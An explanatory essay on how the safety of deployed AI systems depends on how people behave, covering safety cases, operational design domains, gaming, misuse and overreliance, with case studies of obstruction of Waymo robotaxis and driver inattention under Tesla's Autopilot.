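# How people's behaviour limits the safety of deployed AI systems, and what can be known before launch

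## Safety claims that depend on how people behave

Before an AI system goes on sale, its developer usually has to give some reason to think it is safe. Most of the evidence concerns the product itself, such as how often it makes mistakes, how it handles difficult inputs and what its filters block. But how much harm it causes also depends on how the people around it behave. A driver-assistance system is far safer with an attentive driver than with a sleeping one, and a medical chatbot can do more for a patient who mentions every symptom. A *behavioural condition* is an assumption about how people will act that a safety claim depends on.

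The people involved are often users, but they can also be bystanders, who affect a system or are affected by it without using it. Engineers have long stated the conditions under which a machine is safe, but they developed much of that practice for physical conditions such as loads, temperatures and weather, which differ from human behaviour.

### Four systems that are safe on a condition

*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026), a single-author preprint in first draft, gives four examples of neural networks that are safe, or at least worth deploying, as long as some condition holds. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights that training adjusts, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Each example is only a line or two long, which makes it easy to see where people's behaviour matters.

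According to Worden, a network that helps with scientific research is safe if a competent scientist critically evaluates and checks its output. This condition depends entirely on the scientist, who must have the knowledge and time to check the output, and must still check the thousandth output properly after the first 999 were good.

A network inside a computer game is safe if the players never do anything addictive or harmful. This condition also depends entirely on people's behaviour, and "never" makes it very hard to meet. If one player in 100,000 behaves harmfully, a game with a million players has about ten who do, so the condition is not met.

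To count as safe, the self-driving taxi must have better expected driving safety than human drivers, and people must not be able to sabotage it into driving unsafely. An operator can check the first requirement by comparing the taxi's driving with crash records. The second concerns people outside the car, and it covers only unsafe driving. If a crowd surrounded a taxi and kept it from moving, the taxi could block an ambulance and still meet both requirements.

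Worden's remaining example is a network that makes specialist diagnoses better than human doctors do in the same circumstances. The word "circumstances" includes the people involved, which makes them easier to miss here. Somebody has to describe the symptoms or order the scan, and somebody has to act on the answer. Worden's conclusion is also weaker, claiming only that it may be possible to show that deployment is beneficial. A system can be beneficial on balance and still harm some patients whom a doctor would have treated correctly.

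Worden adds that a competent safety engineer or an adversarial lawyer could answer each example with a long list of "Yes, but" objections, many of which depend on how people behave.

Worden argues that safety claims about large neural networks must depend on conditions because testing the networks cannot establish their safety. Engineers normally have a compact theory that predicts a device's output from its input. Tests confirm the theory, which then covers the cases that nobody tested. Steam locomotives, for example, run on rails and very rarely leave them, so their safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches. Worden holds that nobody can have a usable theory of a large neural network, because the only complete description is the list of its billions of weights. Passing a test therefore shows only how the network behaves in that test. Worden concludes that safety must come from a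 guardrail or "sandbox" around the network that can veto its output. An engineer can then claim that the system is safe whatever the network does, as long as some condition holds.

This is too strong as a claim about testing. A tester who draws cases at random from real use can put a limit on the failure rate without a theory of the device. If 3,000 independent cases produce no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But the limit applies only while use resembles the sample, which depends on what people do, so the safety claim still has a behavioural condition. Worden also argues that theories of the social world predict much less than theories of the physical world. If that is right, the behavioural condition is the hardest to support.

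### Safety cases and conditional claims

A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Makers of driverless cars now have to describe their safety case to the state of California before they can deploy there. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the safety case as an argument that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The department adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026).

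*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for example that a model cannot carry out a certain harmful task. Evidence includes test results and field data, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

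A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) starts from the claim that a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp has a less than 1 in 10,000 probability of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The argument under this claim includes "warrants", which state what a step depends on, and "defeaters", which record what could undo a claim. A behavioural condition is a warrant, and every "Yes, but" is a possible defeater. The example claims only that RobotCorp could make a case for deployment once it had put the controls in place and the evidence had met its objectives, not that the agent is safe to deploy now.

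The RobotCorp figure is a probability alone, with severity indicated only by the word "unacceptable". Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to harm, from *risk*, which includes the hazard's probability and severity. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a language model that produces text biased against some groups, with "critical" severity and a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Engineers commonly multiply probability by severity. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines risk more loosely as a "combination" of the two.

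For a claim that rests on a behavioural condition, the probability of harm has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm if the condition holds) × P(it holds) + P(harm if it fails) × P(it fails)

Tests of a product under its intended use measure only the harm it does when people behave as the developer assumed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system never does harm when people behave that way and does harm one time in ten when they don't. To keep the total below 1 in 10,000 uses, people must depart from the assumed behaviour in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. Improving the system's performance under intended use doesn't relax that limit, so the developer has to make those departures rarer or less harmful. If the developer has no estimate of how often they will happen, a flawless test record gives no useful limit on the total.

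The estimate also goes out of date. Feakins and colleagues criticise recent safety cases for the most advanced AI models because they concentrate on the moment of deployment and treat a system as safe when its developer can find nothing wrong with it. In older safety-critical industries, the safety case covers a system from design to decommissioning. The criticism applies especially to conditions about how people behave, since people keep learning about a system after launch. The system may also change, because many applications run on models that an outside company can update without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out.

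### Fog and obstruction

Self-driving vehicles have the best-developed method for writing down the conditions on which a safety claim depends. A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of operating conditions its maker designed it for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016 and lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, along with traffic and road features. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within these conditions and detects when they no longer hold. The vehicle must then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by putting itself into a condition of minimum risk, often a controlled stop.

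Fog is a condition this scheme can handle. Waymo's first California permit for driverless testing, in 2018, covered cars that could cope with fog and light rain, according to the trade publication Automotive Fleet. A maker with poorer sensors could exclude fog from the domain. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires that maker to certify that its design prevents the car from driving itself outside the domain, and to describe how the system identifies weather in which the car should stop and how the car will react.

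The condition "nobody obstructs the car" is harder to rely on than "no driving in fog". The car can detect a person in the road, but it cannot easily tell whether that person is about to move on or means to stay. Stopping is a sensible response to fog, but if someone is trying to hold up the car, entering this safe state completes the obstruction. People who see the trick work may repeat it, whereas fog does not become more frequent because cars stop for it. An operator can also wait for fog to clear, but a taxi service has to operate around people.

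A maker can still write conditions about people into the domain, but supporting them with evidence is difficult. The official definitions' lists of conditions are not exhaustive, and the Californian rules allow a safety case to describe the car's interactions with other road users.

Engineers have found some limits on people's behaviour where that behaviour is simple movement. A 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, expresses assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" road users as limits on quantities such as speed, acceleration and heading. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) set values for these limits using drone recordings of traffic on a university campus in Aachen. They treated one car after another as the self-driving one, picked out four kinds of encounter, and used the largest value they observed as the limit. In 4,416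 encounters between a car and a pedestrian alongside it, no pedestrian moved sideways towards the car's path faster than 0.22 metres per second.

That is a behavioural condition stated as a number, so a designer can test against it. But the recordings last less than three hours, and the largest value in them is a poor guide to the largest that a fleet will meet in a year. There were only three cases of pedestrians walking in front of a car, which Certad and colleagues acknowledge are too few to be representative. The method also measures how people move in ordinary traffic, so it cannot capture what they might do when they notice that a car has no driver.

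Khlaaf proposes extending the operational design domain from cars to AI systems in general, and argues that without one, a general-purpose model has too many risks to assess. One of the scheme's five categories is "Users/agents", which lists roles such as end user, data subject and data labeller. An assessor who follows the scheme therefore knows whom to consider, but must still work out what those people might do.

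### Gaming, misuse, overreliance, dependence and addiction

People break behavioural conditions in several ways, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. These ways differ in who acts, what that person wants, and who is harmed.

| Term | Who acts | Intention | Who bears the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the system | A user or bystander who knows a rule or tendency of the system | To profit from it | Usually other people or the operator | A pedestrian who knows that driverless taxis always yield steps out in front of one to save a wait |
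| Misuse | A user | To do something the developer did not intend, out of malice or carelessness | Often a third party, sometimes the user | A pupil uses an image tool to make a humiliating picture of a classmate |
| Overreliance | A user | To get an ordinary task done | The user, and anyone who depends on the user's judgement | A bookkeeper files a tax return with a chatbot's figures and checks none of them |
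| Emotional dependence | A user | To find comfort or company | Mainly the user | Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening stops seeing friends and cannot bear to give it up |
| Addiction | A user | Often to stop, without success | The user and the user's family | A player who has lost a job through playing all night resolves to quit and cannot |

Overreliance is trusting a system more than its performance justifies, and the product itself may encourage it. Addiction is narrower than attachment or heavy use because it requires impaired control over a behaviour that continues despite harm. Someone can play video games for thirty hours a week without being addicted, or be emotionally dependent on a chatbot they use for half an hour a day. Misuse ranges from criminal use to absent-minded mistakes. Some of it can be predicted from how people ordinarily behave, and EU law requires providers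 of high-risk systems to consider risks that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" (*AI Act Documents*).

Some behaviour is both gaming the system and overreliance. Suppose a car steers itself only while it senses a hand on the wheel, and a driver hangs a weight there to be able to look at a phone. The driver is gaming the system by exploiting a known rule, but does so out of overreliance, believing the car can manage alone. The label matters because it suggests a remedy. If the case is treated only as gaming, the remedy is a better sensor. That would stop the weight from working but wouldn't change the driver's belief, and the driver might then look for another trick.

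Khlaaf distinguishes safety work, which keeps a system from harming its surroundings, from security work, which keeps adversaries from harming the system. Protecting a taxi from sabotage is security work. But a developer who thinks about people only in terms of security will look for attackers and miss the bookkeeper, who means no harm.

Experts rank overreliance differently depending on what they are asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts on 24 risks, in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. One risk was "Overreliance & unsafe use", which was separate from the deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. It ranked eighth when the experts chose the risks that worried them most, and twentieth by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may miss part of what concerned the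 experts. That seems plausible, since the top level of the scale begins at a million deaths or comparable damage, and overreliance tends to harm users one at a time. The panel rated users among the groups most vulnerable to AI risks and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and governments.

"Gaming" also has an unrelated sense, playing computer games, for which "playing" is the clearer word. Worden's game example concerns players, who need not be exploiting anything. A player who talks an AI shopkeeper into giving away its stock is gaming in both senses.

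Six cases have tested safety claims that depend on how people behave: driverless taxis; driver assistance; medical chatbots; computer games with AI characters; OpenAI's GPT-4o, to which some users became attached; and the chatbot Grok's image tool, which people misused on a public social network. The same four questions apply to each: what the developer assumed about people, whether or not anyone wrote it down; what people then did; what the developer knew or tested before launch; and what changed afterwards. The third question is usually the hardest to answer from public records. A fair judgement of the developer depends on it, because missing a problem that no reasonable test would have revealed is a different failure from setting aside a warning.

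## Driverless taxis and the people who obstruct them

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, Phoenix, Denver and several other American cities. By December 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles and were adding about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The cars stop and wait for anyone standing in the way, so people who know this can hold one up on purpose.

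### A game of chicken at the crossing

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) described why pedestrians might step in front of driverless cars four years before Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix. It treats a meeting between a car and a pedestrian as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian nearly always gives way, even when they have priority, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver may be drunk or not looking. A driverless car is never drunk and obeys the law, so a pedestrian who knows this can step out, provided that the car can detect them in time and has room to brake.

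Millard-Ball calls the decision to cross an "implicit, instantaneous probability calculation", in a passage that appears in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. A simple version of the calculation needs three quantities. Let g be what the pedestrian gains by crossing first, L what the pedestrian loses if the car hits them, and p the chance that the car fails to yield. Waiting counts as zero. Someone who steps out gains g with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average stepping out beats waiting when

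(1 − p) × g − p × L > 0

Moving the terms in p to one side gives g > p × (g + L). The pedestrian should therefore cross if

p < g / (g + L)

Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as bad as avoiding a wait is good, so that g = 1 and L = 1,000. The threshold is 1/1,001, or just under 0.001. If a human driver has a 0.002 chance of failing to yield, stepping out is worth 0.998 − 2, or about −1, and the pedestrian waits. If a driverless car has a 0.0001 chance of failing to yield, stepping out is worth 0.9999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, and the pedestrian crosses. The driverless car is twenty times less likely to hit someone who steps out, but in this example pedestrians step out only in front of driverless cars, so only driverless cars hit anyone.

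These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. A pedestrian who thinks a collision is a million times as bad as the wait would cross only if p were below one in a million, and so would wait for both cars. Pedestrians also act on the chance they believe in, which may be far from the real one.

Millard-Ball has in mind a city where most cars drive themselves, which no city has reached yet. But a Waymo is easy to recognise, with sensors on its roof and often an empty driver's seat, so a pedestrian can let the human drivers pass and step out in front of the Waymo, even if it is the only one on the street. If pedestrians couldn't tell driverless cars from others, they would have to go by the average risk. With the figures above, that average drops below the threshold only once about 53 per cent of the cars are driverless.

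Millard-Ball writes that a passenger's journey would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three ways he thinks cities might develop. Pedestrians could take over the centre, with cars dropping passengers at its edge. People could keep driving themselves because driverless cars are too slow. Or governments could put up fences and fine people for jaywalking. A fine penalises stepping out however the car drives. In the example, stepping out is worth about 0.9, so a fine 100 times as large as the gain would deter the pedestrian if the chance of being fined were above 0.9 per cent.

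The model also covers cyclists and other drivers. Cyclists can take the whole lane in front of a car that is sure to brake, and drivers can cut in front of it.

### Vans, cones and eggs

People in Arizona attacked Waymo's self-driving test vans at least 21 times in 2018, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018*, which draws on a New York Times report. One man drove his Jeep head-on at a van until it stopped abruptly. His wife told the Times that he "finds it entertaining to brake hard" in front of the vans. The couple also had a grievance because, they said, one of the vans had nearly hit their ten-year-old son.

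Some of the harassment would have worked on any car. In January 2020 a former Waymo operator braked hard in front of a Waymo in Tempe, causing a crash that put the Waymo's driver in hospital. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo* reports that the car was in manual mode, so the attacker was exploiting a human driver's reaction time.

In July 2023 the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel showed in a TikTok video that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable a driverless taxi run by Waymo or its then rival, Cruise. The method worked specifically on driverless cars. Fortune (2023) reports that the group was campaigning against the expansion of both services, on which a state commission was about to vote. The group complained that the taxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and spied on the public.

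A person who obstructs the car with a cone doesn't have to stay in the road, so L is close to zero and stepping up to the car is worthwhile at almost any value of p. Making the car less predictable would do little to deter that person.

In Denver, one man blocked Waymo cars with cones about 30 times within three months of the service's launch in September 2026. He would stop his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, surround the Waymo with cones and throw eggs at it, and he sometimes drove off and left the cones in place. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the cones work because the software treats them as marking a no-go zone. A Waymo investigator cited "approximately 30 recorded incidents" in the police report quoted by the local news site Denverite, while the headline of Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At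 Waymos* gives the total as more than 30. The Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor, which suggests a motive but doesn't establish one. Waymo put the total cost at about $2,000, or less than $70 an incident.

Obstruction is more serious when someone is in the car. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stood in front of a taxi in San Francisco and asked the passenger for her phone number while she shouted at them to move. In January 2026, according to a New York Times account relayed by the local news site SFist, a man in the same city punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes, screaming at the three people inside for "giving money to a robot". The passengers rang Waymo's support line, whose staff told them to stay in the car and said no override was available. Onlookers gathered,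 and some cheered. The car drove away once the man had moved far enough from it. One of the passengers, Doug Fulop, has stopped using Waymo at night.

A similar attack in May lasted longer. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, relays the San Francisco Chronicle's interview with Sherman Watson, who was in the front passenger seat when two men attacked his taxi late at night. They battered the car for about ten minutes and shattered the windscreen. Watson, who thought his life was in danger, couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

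Waymo had plenty of warning that people would obstruct its cars, from the Arizona attacks of 2018 and from police reports in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler. Ahwatukee Foothills News' *Waymo endures accidents and harassment in Chandler* reports at least 20 police call-outs over 18 months up to 2021, though some were for ordinary collisions. In one call-out, two motorcyclists blocked a Waymo van from leaving a car park until it drove around them.

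But many of those vans had an employee on board. Waymo's main concern in the Arizona attacks was apparently that the employee had to switch off self-driving mode, which interrupted the testing. A trained employee who can do that can also drive away, so these tests could show that people would block a van, but not what it would be like for a customer with no controls to be stuck in one for ten minutes. Waymo could have found that out cheaply before launch by putting a volunteer in the back of a blocked car and having them ring the support line.

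### Evidence on ordinary pedestrians

The people in these reports stopped the cars to protest, frighten somebody, get a phone number or perhaps hurt a competitor, whereas the pedestrians in Millard-Ball's model are trying to save a few seconds at a crossing. The incidents show that people learn how the cars behave and take advantage of it, but not that ordinary pedestrians are doing so in large numbers. News reports can't settle that, because they don't cover the pedestrians who wait at the kerb.

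*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) cites three studies to support the claim that pedestrians "may take advantage" of cars that always yield. The first, Millard-Ball's model, assumes that pedestrians act on the odds that a car will yield, so it can't test whether they do. The second is a questionnaire, which is weak evidence of what people will do on the road. Only the third, an analysis of video, involved watching people in traffic. Together, the studies make the worry reasonable but don't show how common the behaviour is.

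People may step out in front of driverless cars less often than the model suggests. According to Scientific American, social norms influence who gives way, and somebody who waits out of habit or politeness may wait for a driverless car as well. A pedestrian on a wide road may also have to worry about human drivers in the next lane. A good test would compare how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same crossings, then repeat the comparison after locals had lived with driverless cars for a year. If the two rates still matched, that would be strong evidence against the model, at least for cities where driverless cars are still a minority.

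If every pedestrian in a busy area took full advantage of a driverless car, Camara and Fox write, the car would make no progress at all. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot problem". A crowd can also hold up a car that waits for everyone without trying to exploit it, and something close to this happened in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that Waymos had struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians, and that by the end of the fireworks they had stopped in traffic lanes and blocked key streets. Uber also blamed Waymo. Waymo replied that it had served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches successfully. The roads were already congested that night, so it is hard to say how much of the jam the cars caused.

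### One rule for pedestrians and attackers

A car that never drives at a person is safe for a child who runs into the road, but an attacker can also stop it by standing in front of it. Waymo can't make its cars harder to trap this way without making them less safe for the child, unless the cars can tell an attacker from a child. SFist asks whether the car in the January attack should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting the attacker or a pedestrian.

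A car would have to recognise attackers extremely reliably before it could act on that judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 100,000 people who stand in front of a Waymo means harm, and that the software classifies people correctly 99 per cent of the time. For every attacker it identified, it would also mistake about 1,000 harmless people for attackers. Some of them would be drunk, confused or very young, and a car that moved forward would be pushing into them. The benefit would be sparing the passenger a frightening ten minutes and, in the worst case, an assault. A company could reasonably choose to keep the car still, but its passengers would suffer the consequences.

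Human drivers deter people from blocking them partly because nobody can be certain that they will stop. Camara and Fox suggest that driverless cars may likewise need to maintain "a credible threat" of hitting people who block them, or of imposing some smaller penalty. Their model, Sequential Chicken, treats the approach of car and pedestrian as a game played in turns on a road divided into squares, and depends on the value of time and the value of avoiding a crash. In the simpler rule above, restoring the threat means raising p from 0.0001 to about 0.001, so the cars would have to be ten times as likely to hit someone who stepped out, or pedestrians would have to think they were. It is hard to imagine a regulator accepting the higher risk, and a false belief in it is unlikely to last in a city where people watch the cars every day.

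A smaller penalty is easier to defend, but it has to be much more likely. If L is no bigger than g, the threshold rises to at least one half. The car would have to respond with something unpleasant but harmless, such as a loud blast of the horn, more than half the time to make a hurried pedestrian wait, and even that wouldn't deter a man who had come to scream at the car.

Some remedies don't involve threatening anybody. The car could reverse. Axios' *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (2026) describes a ride in August on which another vehicle left the Waymo stranded in an intersection as the light turned red, and the Waymo checked behind itself and backed up behind the line. Reversing might free a car from one person standing in front of it, but not from two people or from one who had put cones all round it. Waymo could also give passengers a horn, or let remote staff drive the car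 out of trouble. A remote driver would still have to decide whether to push past somebody, but then a person watching the scene on a screen would be making that decision.

The rule can also hurt people behind the car. In August 2026 an empty Waymo stopped on a busy Denver street where there was no stop sign, signal or marked crossing. The van behind it stopped, but another car hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. CBS Colorado's *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* reports minor injuries to both drivers. Waymo said that its car had yielded to a pedestrian who was waiting on the kerb and then crossed. The van's driver saw nobody crossing when the Waymo stopped. Police cited the driver who hit the van, which may settle the question of legal fault, but the crash happened because the Waymo gave way where other drivers weren't expecting it to.

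Deterrence has to come from the law if the car can't provide it. Waymo was reluctant to use the law at first. Many of the 2018 police reports in Arizona recorded that the company or its employees didn't want a prosecution, although a spokeswoman denied that it was trying to avoid bad publicity. By 2024, The Independent reported, Waymo was suing people it accused of vandalising its cars. In August 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025), prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism and asked that he stay in custody until trial.

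Those charges depended on damage to the cars, and so did the authorities' decisions elsewhere. Three of the four San Francisco counts were for vandalism causing more than $400 in damage. Denver's prosecutors at first declined to charge the man with the eggs because there was "no damage", according to their spokesman. They later told Denverite that they were gathering evidence of damage and looking for a legal way to make him stop. In Watson's case, San Francisco police recorded the attack as "malicious mischief". Waymo refused to give him the video, and the police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Laws against damage do little about somebody who holds a car still without scratching it, so the expected fine for that in the model is close to zero.

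### More assertive driving

Waymo has responded partly by changing how its cars drive. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that cars once known for letting everybody else go first were changing lanes in a tunnel and setting off from a four-way stop alongside the next car instead of waiting their turn. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and because Waymo couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. He also said that road rules sometimes conflict. For example, a driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't block traffic either, so a Waymo stuck behind a parked delivery lorry now crosses the line, as a human driver would.

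Passengers have noticed an improvement. One San Francisco resident avoided taking Waymos downtown after a double-parked car held hers up for several minutes, but she now uses them there. The Axios reporter found the Denver car "surprisingly decisive" and cautious, "but not to a fault". There have been drawbacks too. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for making an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. California has since adopted rules that let police cite the company that runs the car.

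It is unclear whether the change has made the cars safer or more dangerous. At the time of Bindley's article, Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covered 100 million miles in five cities and didn't separate the newer driving style from the old one. Measuring the effect would require crash rates and delays on the same streets from before and after the change.

Most of the examples of Waymos driving more assertively involve other vehicles. The cars now give way less readily to drivers who take advantage of them, but SFist noted in March 2026 that they were still very cautious near crossings when pedestrians were about. One man told Bindley that a Waymo at a crossing had started accelerating as soon as he was past the front of it. That saves the car a second or two, but wouldn't help it against somebody who stayed in front. The attacks on Fulop's and Watson's taxis both came after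 Bindley's article. However, the man at the crossing concluded that Waymo had made its cars more aggressive, and a pedestrian who believes that may be slower to step out, regardless of how likely the car is to stop.

### The crash record

The best argument for the cautious rule is that the cars rarely hurt anyone seriously. Waymo reported in late 2025 that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death than human drivers over the same distance. Denver7 cites company data from 2026 showing 84 per cent fewer crashes involving cyclists. These are the company's own figures, although Westword, a Denver newspaper, reports that Waymo's study comparing crash rates was peer-reviewed.

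Westword also reports that since 2020 Waymo's cars had been in more than 1,600 collisions that led to a police report, three of them fatal. The Waymo was not considered at fault in any of the three. In two, a human driver ran into an empty Waymo from behind, and the third involved a jaywalking pedestrian. Three fatal collisions are too few to give a precise death rate, because a count of three would not be surprising even if the true average over that distance were below one or nearly nine. The figures for serious injuries are better evidence because such crashes are more common.

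This record comes from real streets, so it already reflects how pedestrians and other drivers behave around the cars. If many people are stepping out in front of Waymos because they trust them to stop, that hasn't been enough to erase the cars' safety advantage. This is good evidence that people won't behave so recklessly around driverless taxis that the taxis become more dangerous than ordinary ones. But the record covers the present mix of traffic, and the result could change if most cars became driverless or if people grew bolder.

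But crash statistics leave out most of the harm from obstruction. They don't count the six minutes when someone kept Fulop's taxi from moving, or an ambulance that can't get past a stopped taxi. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of reported incidents in which Waymos failed to yield to pedestrians, got in the way of emergency crews or drove into construction zones and flooded streets. In Austin, city leaders said that the cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting. Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it had more than halved the number of emergency calls it made about passengers. A low rate is compatible with the reported incidents. To judge the service as a whole, a city would need counts of blocked roads and trapped passengers per million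 rides as well as crashes per million miles.

Passengers also disagree about whether a driver would have helped. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology writer, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on electric bikes surrounded it, banged on the windows and tried to open the doors. He told the New York Times that he had felt safer than he would have in an ordinary taxi, because the car's cameras were recording everything and a human driver might have panicked and tried to make him hand over his wallet or phone to get rid of the attackers. Fulop, however, wanted someone who could drive away. A human driver might have done either, and the passenger couldn't have known which in advance.

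## Driver assistance and the drivers who stop watching

A Tesla driver using Autopilot has to watch the road throughout the journey, unlike a Waymo passenger, who can sleep. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class the combination as Level 2 driver assistance, which means the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises it and stays responsible for what it does.

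The claim that Autopilot is safe therefore depends on how drivers behave, as Tesla stated openly. The owner's manual limits Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Each time a driver switched Autosteer on, the car also displayed a message about keeping hands on the wheel and being ready to take over. But Tesla let drivers switch it on on roads the manual excluded, and the car could not directly detect whether they were paying attention.

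### Why drivers stop watching

People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. In further experiments, telling people straight away whether they had caught or missed a jump largely prevented the decline.

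Drivers rarely get that kind of feedback. A driver who spends an hour reading messages usually arrives at the same time as one who watches the road, and has also dealt with the messages. Every uneventful trip makes watching seem less necessary. When the car makes a mistake, a driver who has stopped watching must look up, work out what is wrong and act. At 62 mph, the car travels about 91 feet for each second this takes.

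Improving the system can make it more dangerous if drivers come to trust it and watch less closely. The crash rate is roughly the number of failures per mile that need the driver to step in, multiplied by the chance that the driver fails to do so in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system fails once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one failure in 50. It then crashes about once every 50,000 miles. If an update cuts failures to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver now trusts the car and misses three in ten, it crashes about once every 33,000 miles.

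This effect is limited because u can't exceed 1. A system that failed once in ten million miles would crash no more often than that, even if the driver slept all the way. Inattention is a problem in less reliable systems, whose failures are too rare to keep a driver alert but still too common for the car to drive safely without one.

*Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan and colleagues, 2021) followed drivers as they got used to such a system. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. Ten had a Volvo S90 whose Pilot Assist could both steer and control speed, and the other ten had a Range Rover Evoque that could only control speed. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement,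 such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, while using Pilot Assist. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on as when they drove the car themselves.

Ten drivers are too few to give a reliable figure for drivers in general, and a driver whose hands are off the wheel may still be watching the road. But the study followed the same people over time, so the change is unlikely to have come from careless drivers choosing cars with more automation. A developer could run a trial like this before launch, since it needs only a few cars, some cameras and a month.

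### What the regulator found

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first investigated Tesla's Autopilot after a Model S hit a lorry crossing its path in May 2016. NHTSA closed the investigation without identifying a defect trend, but said it had not ruled out a defect. By then, Tesla had introduced a "strike out" rule that disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored the warnings.

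NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. When it expanded the investigation in June 2022, the agency wrote that a driver's misuse of a car "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the misuse was foreseeable from the design (quoted in IoT World Today, *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Autopilot*, 2022). Tesla therefore could not answer the investigation simply by showing that drivers had ignored the manual.

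NHTSA reviewed 956 Tesla crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489 for reasons such as too little data or another driver being at fault. It sorted the other 467 into three groups (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had turned off Autosteer by moving the wheel, apparently without realising it, and the car ran off the road with nobody steering.

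The frontal crashes, 13 of which were fatal and killed 14 people in total, give the clearest evidence about attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 109 for which investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of these, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59 for ten seconds or more. Investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

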